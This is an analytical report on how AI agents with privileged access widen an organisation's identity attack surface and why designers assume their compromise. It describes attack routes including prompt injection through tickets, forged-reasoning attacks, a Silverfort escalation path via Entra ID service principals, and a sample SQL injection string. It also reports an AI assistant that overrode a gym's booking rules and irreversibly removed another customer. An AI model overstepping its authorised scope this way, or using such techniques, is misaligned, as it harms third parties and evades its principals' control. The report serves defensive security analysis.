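# AI agents with privileged access: how they widen the identity attack surface, and why their compromise should be assumed in design

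## Identity systems, privileged access and what it means for an agent to be compromised

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text. Organisations have begun to use agents to reset passwords, answer security requests and work on machines that hold cryptographic keys. These tasks bring the agent close to the organisation's identity system, the software that records who and what exists in the organisation, checks their credentials and grants them access. Examples include Okta and Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID. Other software relies on these systems' identity checks, so an attacker who can change the results can pose as somebody else almost anywhere.

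The identity attack surface is all the accounts, credentials, permissions and recovery procedures that an attacker could use to act as someone else. An agent enlarges it because it has its own account and credentials, and sometimes it can also change other people's. Some security specialists conclude that organisations should assume an attacker will one day control any agent with such access, and should build their systems to withstand this.

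### One sign-in, step by step

When an accountant opens her employer's payroll application, it sends her to the identity system, which holds her account, a record of her name, department and groups. The identity system authenticates her by asking for her password and a code from her phone. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls an "authenticator", such as a password or a cryptographic device, bound to the account. Strictly, a credential is the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, but in everyday security talk the word means the secret itself, such as a password, a private key, or an API key (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password).

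The identity system then tells the payroll application that she has signed in. It may also issue an access token, a digital pass, usually short-lived, that lets its holder call a service with stated permissions. One permission might let her read salary records, and another might let her change them. When she opens a record, the software checks her request against her permissions and allows or refuses it. This decision is called authorisation, and it can go wrong even when authentication has worked correctly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out for a particular person or task.

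When an accountant forgets her password, the help desk verifies her identity and sets a new one. NIST calls this account recovery, the ability to regain ownership of an account. Anyone who can perform a recovery can also give a stranger access to the account, so the help desk is part of the attack surface even though it stores no passwords.

Privileged access is permission to change other people's access, security settings or critical systems. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current task needs. Standing access breaks this rule because it stays on even when no task needs it. Just-in-time access is instead granted for one task and withdrawn when the task ends.

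### Accounts for software, and the systems at the top

A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. A nightly backup job needs one, and so does a script that copies orders from a web shop into the company's books. *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*, a May 2026 report from Semperis, which sells protection and recovery for identity systems, cites a Microsoft estimate of roughly ten non-human identities for every human one in 2018, moving towards a hundred. Agents have such identities too, but behave differently from most other software that uses them. Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An agent turns a goal into a series of actions, picks its tools along the way, and uses what it has just read to decide what to do next. It may exist for only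 seconds, or pass part of the work to other agents. It can also gain powers without any change to its code, for example when an agent approved to read a calendar later gets a tool for sending email. An administrator can therefore infer less than usual from the account's name about what the account will do.

In Entra ID, an application signs in and receives permissions under an identity called a service principal. Registering an application creates one application object, which Microsoft describes as a template. Each organisation that uses the application has its own service principal, a local copy that defines what the application can do there. An HR program that three companies use has one application object and three service principals, each with the permissions that the company's administrator approved. According to *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, an analysis by the identity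 security company Silverfort, the AI agent identities in Microsoft's new platform are a special kind of service principal.

Tier 0 comprises the identity systems and everything able to control them; whoever controls Tier 0 controls the organisation's other systems. The term comes from a Microsoft scheme for Active Directory with three levels of administrative account. UT Austin's version of the scheme, *Permission Tier Model*, includes every account, group or other asset with "direct or indirect" administrative control of the directory. It rates them all as equally sensitive, since each can in effect take control of the rest. Indirect control matters a great deal for agents. A help-desk account that can reset a directory administrator's password belongs in Tier 0 if the new password is enough to sign in, because its holder can then sign in as that administrator. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise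 access architecture*, which sets out the successor to the three-level scheme, renames Tier 0 the "control plane" and adds central access enforcement and network controls. It lists AI agents as a separate access pathway, alongside users and applications.

### Three kinds of access, and what an attacker gains from each

A help desk ticket is a logged request, for example from an employee who cannot sign in or a contractor who needs the VPN, the encrypted connection that lets people outside the office reach the internal network. Agents already resolve such tickets at 29% of the organisations in the Semperis survey, and to do so they need permission to set passwords or grant VPN access. An attacker who controls such an agent does not need to steal an employee's password, because the agent can set a new one. The attacker gains every account the agent can reset, everything those accounts can access,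 and perhaps a way into the network from outside.

How much the attacker gains depends on the set-up. If the agent can reset only ordinary staff passwords, and signing in still requires a code from the employee's phone, the attacker may get very little. If the agent can also register a new phone, the attacker can get past that check, and if it can reset administrators' passwords, it may open the way to Tier 0. Support agents often hold more permissions than they need, according to Semperis, and the extra permissions can also let an agent change security settings or lock whole teams out of their accounts.

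An agent that runs on an employee's computer may also have access that appears in no list of its permissions. SSH (Secure Shell) is a standard way to log in to a remote server and run commands on it. Its users often identify themselves with a private key, a secret that NIST defines as uniquely associated with its owner and not made public. Developers and administrators commonly keep these keys as files on their own machines, near the encryption keys that unlock stored data. Software running under the employee's account, including an agent, can often read those files without anyone granting it access.

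An attacker who takes over the agent can copy the keys and use them from another machine. Switching the agent off then achieves little, because each server will accept a stolen key until someone removes it from that server. The agent can also search for secrets on the attacker's behalf. Semperis describes an intruder who asks, "What secrets are on this machine?" and receives an inventory, which may include password managers and open browser sessions.

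The third kind of access consists of permissions in the identity system itself. An agent might create accounts for new staff, move people between groups or remove old access rights. An attacker can use its permissions to add an account to a powerful group or relax the rules on who may sign in from where. He can also take over an application. In Entra ID, according to Silverfort, he assigns an account he controls as the owner of a service principal, adds a new secret to that service principal, and signs in as the application with all its permissions. About 99% of the customer environments that Silverfort examined had at least one service principal with privileged permissions, so there is usually a worthwhile target. The new owner and secret remain in place after the agent is removed.

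An identity's reach, which security practitioners call its blast radius, is everything an attacker can do or get to after compromising it. The three kinds of access can combine to extend this reach. Semperis describes a hypothetical sequence in which a compromised agent finds secrets on a local machine, uses them to impersonate an administrator, exploits excess permissions to get to the identity system, and then alters policies and groups so that the intruder can stay. Each step uses a kind of access that organisations do give to agents.

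### Four routes to a compromised agent

In the broad sense useful for design, an agent is compromised when someone or something uses its permissions for a purpose the organisation did not authorise. This can happen when a credential is stolen, the agent is steered, the code around the model is faulty, or the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested.

An attacker can steal an agent's credential without interacting with its language model. A service that receives the stolen API key or token treats the attacker as the agent. Service accounts have always had this weakness. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, covered "artificial intelligence and other software-based agents" that manage security. It noted that software may face weaker sign-in requirements than people do, such as an API key where a human administrator would need multi-factor authentication (at least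 two different kinds of proof). Surapani and colleagues add that a static key gives the receiving service no way to distinguish the intended agent from an intruder.

Steering an agent means changing what it does with its credential, without taking the credential. An attacker may pretend to be a locked-out colleague and persuade the agent to reset a password. The attacker may also use prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the body of a ticket, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is hard to avoid when, for example, the agent has permission to use an inbox, because strangers can write to it.

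The confused deputy problem is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them, and NIST warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent this way. AI agents give attackers a new way to do this. Misusing a conventional service account without its credential generally requires a flaw in the program or its configuration, but a plausible sentence may be enough to misuse an agent, because agents are built to act on ordinary language.

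The code around a model receives requests, holds credentials and calls tools, and it should check that the requester is authorized for each action. If that check is missing or too loose, an attacker can get through without deceiving the model. In February 2026, Silverfort found a failure of this type in the software that manages agent identities. Microsoft had created a role, Agent ID Administrator, whose documented powers covered only objects related to agents. But a user with that role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents, and then sign in as them. In a demonstration, Silverfort's researchers took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role. Microsoft completed the fix by 9 April 2026. Ordinary permission checks like these have long failed for service accounts too. In this case, the flaw arose because Microsoft had built agent identities on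 top of an older identity type, and permissions meant for the new type also applied to the old one.

Finally, an agent may do harm on its own while trying to complete a legitimate task. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The assistant did what its user wanted by means the user had not approved, and Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour.

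No attacker took part, so in ordinary usage this is a malfunction, not a compromise. It belongs with the other routes because narrow permissions and a way to reverse changes limit the damage whatever the cause. Conventional automation also makes mistakes, and in 2020 NIST ranked error above trickery as a risk of automated security administration. The biggest risk, it said, was that software would mistake harmless activity for an attack, or an attack for harmless activity. But an agent's possible failures are harder to list beforehand than a script's, because an agent can arrive at a harmful method that no programmer wrote down, while a faulty script does only what its code prescribes.

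### What "assume compromise" means

This report examines Semperis' claim, on the last page of its findings, that if an organisation lets AI touch "keys, tickets, or Tier 0 systems", its leaders "must assume those agents will eventually be compromised" and design their identity systems, backups and controls to match. Semperis sells products for that purpose, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. The idea is much older than the company's report.

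In December 2010, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that her agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. eWeek called this "old advice" even then. The advice contradicted the common practice of defending a network at its edge and trusting everything inside. NIST compares such a trusted zone to the area of an airport beyond the security checkpoint, where passengers and staff mingle freely because everyone has passed the same screening. An intruder who gets past the checkpoint meets no further obstacle.

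Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, replaced this trust in location with checks on individual requests. NIST wrote in 2020 that zero-trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment", and that devices should always act as if this were true. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) lists "Assume breach" among its guiding principles, with the instruction to deny access by default and watch all activity for signs of intrusion. Microsoft applies the same principle to its own cloud by treating applications, services, identities and networks as already compromised.

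These statements mix forecasts with a design rule. NSA makes a forecast when it writes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and so does Microsoft when it describes major security events as a question of when, not if. NIST's "as if" is a design rule, and Semperis' sentence contains both. Assuming compromise, as a design rule, means building a system so that damage stays limited and repairable when an attacker controls a given component. An engineer can follow this rule while believing that no attacker is present today.

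Designing for an agent's compromise requires different evidence from predicting it. In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, a compromise would cost €10 million, and better containment would cut that loss to €1 million. Containment then saves an expected 0.02 × €9 million, or €180,000 a year, and is worth buying for less than that, even though the agent very probably won't be compromised that year. The prediction depends on how many agents there are and how long they run. If ten such agents run for five years with independent risks, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. At this level of risk, it is fair to predict an eventual compromise somewhere in the fleet, but not the compromise of a particular agent next year. However, agents that share a model or software do not have independent risks, so several may be compromised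 together.

Zero trust was meant mainly to counter an intruder on the network, and it helps less when the intruder controls something with valid permissions. NIST acknowledges that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still get into the employee database, because that employee is allowed to. Checking every request limits a compromised agent to its own permissions, which helps only if those permissions are narrow. Even that limit can fail if the agent has Tier 0 permissions. The checks depend on components that decide and enforce access, and NIST warns that someone with administrative control over their rules could make unapproved changes. An attacker who compromises an agent with that control can use it to rewrite the rules meant to contain the agent.

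## What surveys show about the access organisations give to agents

Most published evidence about the access organisations give to agents comes from surveys of IT and security staff, and companies that sell security products paid for nearly all of these surveys. The results are still useful, but small differences in wording change them a lot.

### The Semperis questions

In early 2026 the market research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,100 organisations in the US, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Australia and Singapore for Semperis. It asked whether they were using AI agents to handle security-related help-desk tickets, such as password resets and VPN access. Of the organisations surveyed, 29% said they were, and another 64% said they would be within the next year. Semperis leads with the combined figure of 93% who use such agents or plan to. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Most Organizations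 Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks*, presents planned use as current use.

The 29% matters more than the plans, because an attacker can only take over an agent that exists. Respondents can also check whether an agent is in use. A plan is easy to report, but the organisation may delay it, drop it or settle for a less powerful agent. The plans do show that use is likely to grow, since the share would pass 60% even if only half of the planners went ahead. But the 29% doesn't show what the agents can do. "Handling" a ticket might mean setting a new password, which requires permission over other people's accounts, or it might only mean sorting the request and passing it to a person.

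Other surveys make the 29% plausible. About three-quarters of organisations already used AI agents of some kind in a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 41% had agents for infrastructure or IT operations in a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body.

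The next Semperis figure is harder to interpret. Censuswide asked what percentage of the workforce had AI installed on local machines, "where it can access SSH and encryption keys". Of the organisations surveyed, 92% gave a figure above zero, and the global result was 40% of the workforce. Censuswide did not ask separately whether the AI had this access, so a respondent whose staff use a chat program that cannot open their files had no obvious way to say so. The 92% is therefore good evidence that AI software is on staff computers, but weaker evidence that it can read keys there. It also doesn't show whether anyone decided to grant the access, or whether an agent has ever opened a key. But an attacker needs only the access, so an organisation may be exposed even if it never decided to grant it.

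65% of respondents said that AI identities were registered, authenticated and authorised in their organisation, 27% said this was partially true, and 6% said they did not track them at all. "Partially" could mean that all three happen for some agents, or that one of them happens for every agent. Organisations can't register agents they don't know about, so the 65% were describing at most the agents they knew of.

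Finally, 32% of respondents said they were "very confident" of fully regaining control of their identity systems if an AI agent exposed an administrator's credentials to an attacker. They could answer only yes or no, so the other 68% includes anyone who was only fairly confident. The Cloud Security Alliance used a graded scale to ask about an easier task, quickly cutting off a misbehaving agent's access. Of its respondents, 29% were very confident, 35% were moderately confident, and 30% were slightly or not at all confident.

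On the Semperis question, 53% of US respondents and 12% of French respondents called themselves very confident, according to a Semperis (2026) press release, although a third of organisations in each country already used help-desk agents. American companies may be better prepared, or American respondents may be readier to call themselves very confident. The survey can't separate the two because it measured confidence, not ability. Only a recovery exercise would show whether the 32% are right. Alex Weinert, Semperis' chief product officer, thinks many organisations are "way too optimistic".

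The industry breakdowns are even less reliable because some of the groups appear to be very small. The oil and gas results include 11%, 33%, 78%, 89% and 100%, which fit a group of nine respondents. The government results fit a group of about 25, so the 4% of government bodies that were very confident of recovery would be a single respondent.

### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Logs record an agent's actions under the identity it uses. If a coding agent works under an engineer's account, the log shows her name whether she or the agent deleted a server. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% of organisations ran agents under a person's identity, 43% used shared service accounts, and only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Respondents could pick several answers, and many evidently use a mixture.

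One survey suggests that about a third of organisations are sure they can tell agents' activity from people's. Baron concludes from it that 68% cannot clearly distinguish the two, but that figure includes every respondent who did not choose "very clearly", even those who could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, financed the survey and helped to write the questions.

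Three surveys from the second half of 2026 point the same way:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports on a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks. 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, and 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens.
- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's previous 30 days.
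- Illumio, which sells tools for dividing up networks to contain intruders, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. 49% could fully see and audit every action an agent took, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports. That leaves 51% who could not.

Although the surveys differ in their questions and samples, between 40% and 51% of respondents in each report a gap in their records. This is the most consistent result in the surveys. If an agent is compromised, an investigator who cannot separate its actions from its owner's may not be able to work out what the intruder changed.

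The agreement disappears when the question is vaguer. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 84% of respondents in the same Illumio survey claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, while 49% said they could audit every action.

### Confidence and practice

Respondents see excessive access as more of a problem for agents in general than for their own. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, while in EMA's survey, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their own agents did not have too much access.

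In the same EMA survey, only 33% of organisations gave a new agent just the access its task required, while 38% granted broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, TechInformed reports. At least 61% of the sample must therefore have been confident that their agents had no excess access even though they did not start new agents on least privilege. Some may reduce permissions later, but only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act.

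Okta, which sells an identity system, has published two surveys that seem to contradict each other, both conducted by the research firm Apprize360. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in March. It found that 90% of the executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, although 52% of the workers had used such tools without approval. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), whose data was completed in June, surveyed 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives. Only 47% of them were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, and 46% that they could control what agents accessed.

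The June figure is about half the one from three months earlier because the surveys asked different people different questions. The June respondents were people whose job includes finding the agents, and "all agents" is a stricter test than "AI tools". A survey by Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, used an even stricter test and got a lower figure. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed said they had full visibility of their agents, and that Rubrik thought even this was probably too high.

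Results on identity show a similar pattern. Semperis found that 65% of respondents register AI identities. In EMA's survey, 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. EMA also found that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. The use of shared credentials is harder to estimate. Okta's June survey found that 21% of organisations managed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance reported 43% for shared accounts, but it counted any organisation where some agents used one.

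Few surveys come as close as Semperis' to measuring agents' permission over other people's accounts. The nearest is Illumio's, in which 26% of respondents were comfortable with letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised, though some of their organisations may never have allowed it. Still, both surveys suggest that a substantial minority, around a quarter, already accept agents in this role.

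### What scanning tools find

Telemetry, the data that software collects automatically from running systems, does not depend on what survey respondents know or want to admit. While investigating the flaw in Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role, Silverfort looked at its customers' Entra ID tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own copy of the service) and found privileged service principals in about 99% of them. Most of these accounts could belong to ordinary applications, so the finding does not show that AI agents hold such privileges.

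Just over half of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined used Microsoft's agent identities, and almost half of those, or roughly a quarter of all the tenants, had more than 100. Microsoft still labelled the platform a preview at the time. These counts are stronger evidence of adoption than questionnaire answers, but Silverfort does not state how many tenants it examined, and its customers are not a random sample. The counts also leave out agents that run under an employee's account or a shared one, which the Cloud Security Alliance found to be common.

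A scan of employees' computers can catch some of these. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents. When it switched on an agent-discovery tool from the security firm CrowdStrike in August 2026, the tool found 18,000. CrowdStrike's president told the story while launching a product, and the total depends on what the tool counts as one agent. But the case shows how a survey can go wrong even when respondents are honest, since a manager asked in July whether the company registered its agents could have said yes with the 300 in mind.

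Neither method shows how many agents can change someone else's access, which is what matters most here. To find out, a researcher would need to list the agents in a representative set of organisations and check each one's effective permissions, including any it could gain through keys or other accounts.

### What the sponsors sell

The companies behind these surveys tend to reach conclusions that suit their products. Semperis stresses recovery of identity systems, Okta advises giving every agent its own identity, and Illumio recommends strict limits on what AI can reach. All three may be right, but a sponsor can influence the result without making up answers, by choosing the questions, respondents and headlines.

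Incident counts show how much those choices matter. The highest count comes from an Economist Enterprise study, supported by Rubrik and reported by AAP. The lowest comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity.

| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% | Over 800 business decision-makers, all with agents in live use | AAP |
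| An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Lagonsin |
| An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% | 202 technology and security leaders at firms deploying or evaluating agents | Mascellino |
| An AI-related security issue or close call in the past year | 58% | 292 executives | Okta |
| A security incident related to an agent | Nearly half | Organisations in the survey for Zenity | Cloud Security Alliance |

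Organisations without agents cannot have incidents with them, so surveys that exclude these organisations will report higher incident rates. Defining an incident broadly also raises the rate. Illumio's 76% includes organisations where AI made a recommendation that would have created a risk if someone had followed it. EMA's 65% combines 29% that reported a measurable effect on the organisation with 36% that caught the problem before it had one. None of these totals separates attackers taking over agents from agents making their own mistakes, so they cannot be used as rates of compromise.

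Sponsors can also overstate survey results. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many had left working credentials behind. But EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production. Of the respondents, 19% said these were paused indefinitely and 12% said they had been dropped, so the 31% is a share of respondents, not of pilots. Okta similarly concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents than to people. Its evidence is that 34% of executives said they always apply the same controls to both, but the rest may include many who usually do.

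Respondents are also biased, often in the opposite direction from the companies that publish the surveys. People responsible for security have a reason to describe their controls as complete, and they cannot report agents they have not found. Figures such as Semperis' 65% for registration are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, even though Semperis has an interest in alarming its readers.

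## The theoretical case for expecting compromise

Surveys show that many organisations give agents sensitive work, but not how likely an attacker is to take over an agent. The theoretical case for expecting compromise begins with the original confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler and the help-desk agent

In the 1970s, the company Tymshare sold time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true story" of how a user destroyed the company's billing records without breaking into anything.

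Tymshare's users ran a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record them in a file called STAT in SYSX and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing file, BILL, was there too. A user who had learned its name chose BILL as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and let it overwrite the bills.

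Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. Rejecting all file names in SYSX would have blocked any users who had good reason to write there, and rejecting only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its owner, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

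A help-desk agent that reads tickets from strangers and can reset passwords is in the same position:

| Tymshare's compiler | Help-desk agent |
|---|---|
| The user who ran the compiler | The stranger who wrote the ticket |
| The file name he supplied | The account he names in the ticket |
| Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | Permission to reset any staff password |
| STAT, the file that needed the permission | The accounts of employees who really are locked out |
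| BILL | The finance director's account |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's permission | The identity system, which checks the agent's permission |

In both cases, the final check succeeds because it tests the permissions of the program carrying out the request, not those of the person making it. The agent is allowed to reset the finance director's password, and nobody checks whether the stranger is. Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, but the stranger can try to influence both which action the agent takes and which account it acts on.

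Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not give it one for BILL because he had none. An agent could work this way for an employee who has signed in, using a permission from her that covers only her own account. But an employee who has forgotten her password cannot sign in, so she has no authority to pass on, and the agent has to use its own. Something must first establish who she is. If the agent decides this by reading the ticket, the stranger can try to deceive it through what he writes there.

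Surapani and colleagues propose tracking who delegated authority to whom and where the text that prompted an action came from, which a simple permission check doesn't cover. For a password reset, the record of the text's origin would show that the request came from a stranger's ticket.

### Instructions and data in a language model

SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks similar but has a dependable fix. Suppose a staff directory takes whatever a visitor types and pastes it between the quotation marks in this command:

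`SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = '...'`

A visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`. The first quotation mark closes the name, and the rest becomes a condition in the command that is true for every row, so the database returns the whole staff list. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs. The database parses the command's structure and treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. It looks for an employee named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody.

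A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's ticket as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model converts all the tokens into lists of numbers in the same way, then calculates which token is likely to come next. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that "there is only ever 'next token'". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets software separate code from data, but ordinary language has no grammar that does this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A help desk agent also cannot simply ignore everything a ticket asks for, because a ticket is a request.

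Developers do label the parts of the sequence, using special markers to show which text comes from the user, which from a tool such as a web browser, and which is the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, where it gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was still 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as user text.

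Style also affected what models did. Attacks using forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after Ye and colleagues rephrased the reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument. So a label can influence a model, but an attacker can outweigh it by writing in the right style, which is not possible with a parameterised query.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit on what any defence inside such a model can guarantee. They require that a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or write to its memory depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. A model fails this test if it refuses a harmful request but complies when the attacker adds a string of meaningless characters.

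Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal representation of a text whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 if the two sets of representations are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best guess is still wrong 1% of the time. Untrusted text also feeds into the same calculation that selects a tool, and finite training cannot cover an unlimited number of encodings. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared process can guarantee perfect protection.

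The proof is weakest where it moves from single words to words in context. Single words in trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap, because "the" has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. But a model makes its decisions from words in context, and Pant and colleagues assume that those representations overlap too. Experiments by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible for the models they tested. Even if it holds, the lack of a guarantee does not establish how often attacks succeed, which could be one time in ten or one in a billion. The result also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tool use to an ordinary program outside the model.

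Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop someone from lying to the help desk. The message "I'm Dana from payroll and I've lost my phone" may be false, but it contains no strange characters or hidden command, and Pant and colleagues' requirement allows the model to act on what it means. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. A filter that screens incoming text then has to detect lies, often without the context it needs.

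### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did, but David C thinks they can only make a language model harder to confuse and limit the consequences. He says only that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

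The laboratories said much the same in late 2025. In November Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. In December OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser agent, compared the problem to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These statements carry some weight because both companies sell agents and would gain from being able to promise safety, although an early warning also protects them from blame when an attack succeeds.

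Reports had become more hopeful by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses and then used to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model failed on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's model in 129 browser scenarios when two added safeguards were on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

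Neither result is a general solution. OpenAI found new threats as it scaled up the training, and still recommends other safeguards around the model. According to Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, Anthropic's safeguards allowed malware to start on a machine, then blocked the command Claude used to try to stop it. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026).

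*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the boldest prediction, conjecturing that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It bases this on attackers' repeated success against such defences, first in image-recognition models and then in language models. The paper therefore recommends that designers treat the model as an operating system treats any program it runs, as something that may misbehave. Past failures don't prove that future defences will fail, and the 2026 results are the best reason so far to doubt the conjecture. But an organisation choosing an agent's permissions today has no guarantee that such defences will hold.

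### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who is unlikely to succeed on any one attempt can still compromise an agent by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Someone who can send tickets automatically can easily make a thousand attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one success is 63%. If one in ten thousand succeeds (p = 0.0001), it is 9.5%. OpenAI's 0.05% rate would give 39%, but that rate is for direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they would in a ticket.

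The other half of the calculation is the damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Training has reduced the likelihood, according to Anthropic, while the potential harm grows as agents get more access. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. In this invented example, a takeover costs €10 million if the agent can reset every password in the company, and €100,000 if it can reset only those of a small group of low-risk accounts:

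| Change | Chance of a takeover in 1,000 attempts | Loss from a takeover | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | €10 million | €6.3 million |
| p cut tenfold | 9.5% | €10 million | €950,000 |
| Reach cut a hundredfold | 63% | €100,000 | €63,000 |
| Both | 9.5% | €100,000 | €9,500 |

Cutting p tenfold reduces the expected loss only by a factor of about 6.6, because at the higher rate many runs of 1,000 attempts contain several successes, and preventing some of them can still leave the attacker with one. If p starts at 1%, a takeover is almost certain, and a tenfold cut reduces the expected loss only by a factor of 1.6. When hostile attempts are rare, cutting p tenfold reduces the expected loss nearly as much as cutting reach tenfold.

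The table compares a tenfold cut in p with a hundredfold cut in reach, which favours cutting reach. The comparison is fair only if the larger cut is possible. It often is, because an administrator can remove most of an agent's permissions in an afternoon, whereas reducing p usually means waiting for a better model. A cut in reach also protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's example, which Willison quotes, is that an attacker cannot extract credentials from an agent's sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) if the credentials never enter it.

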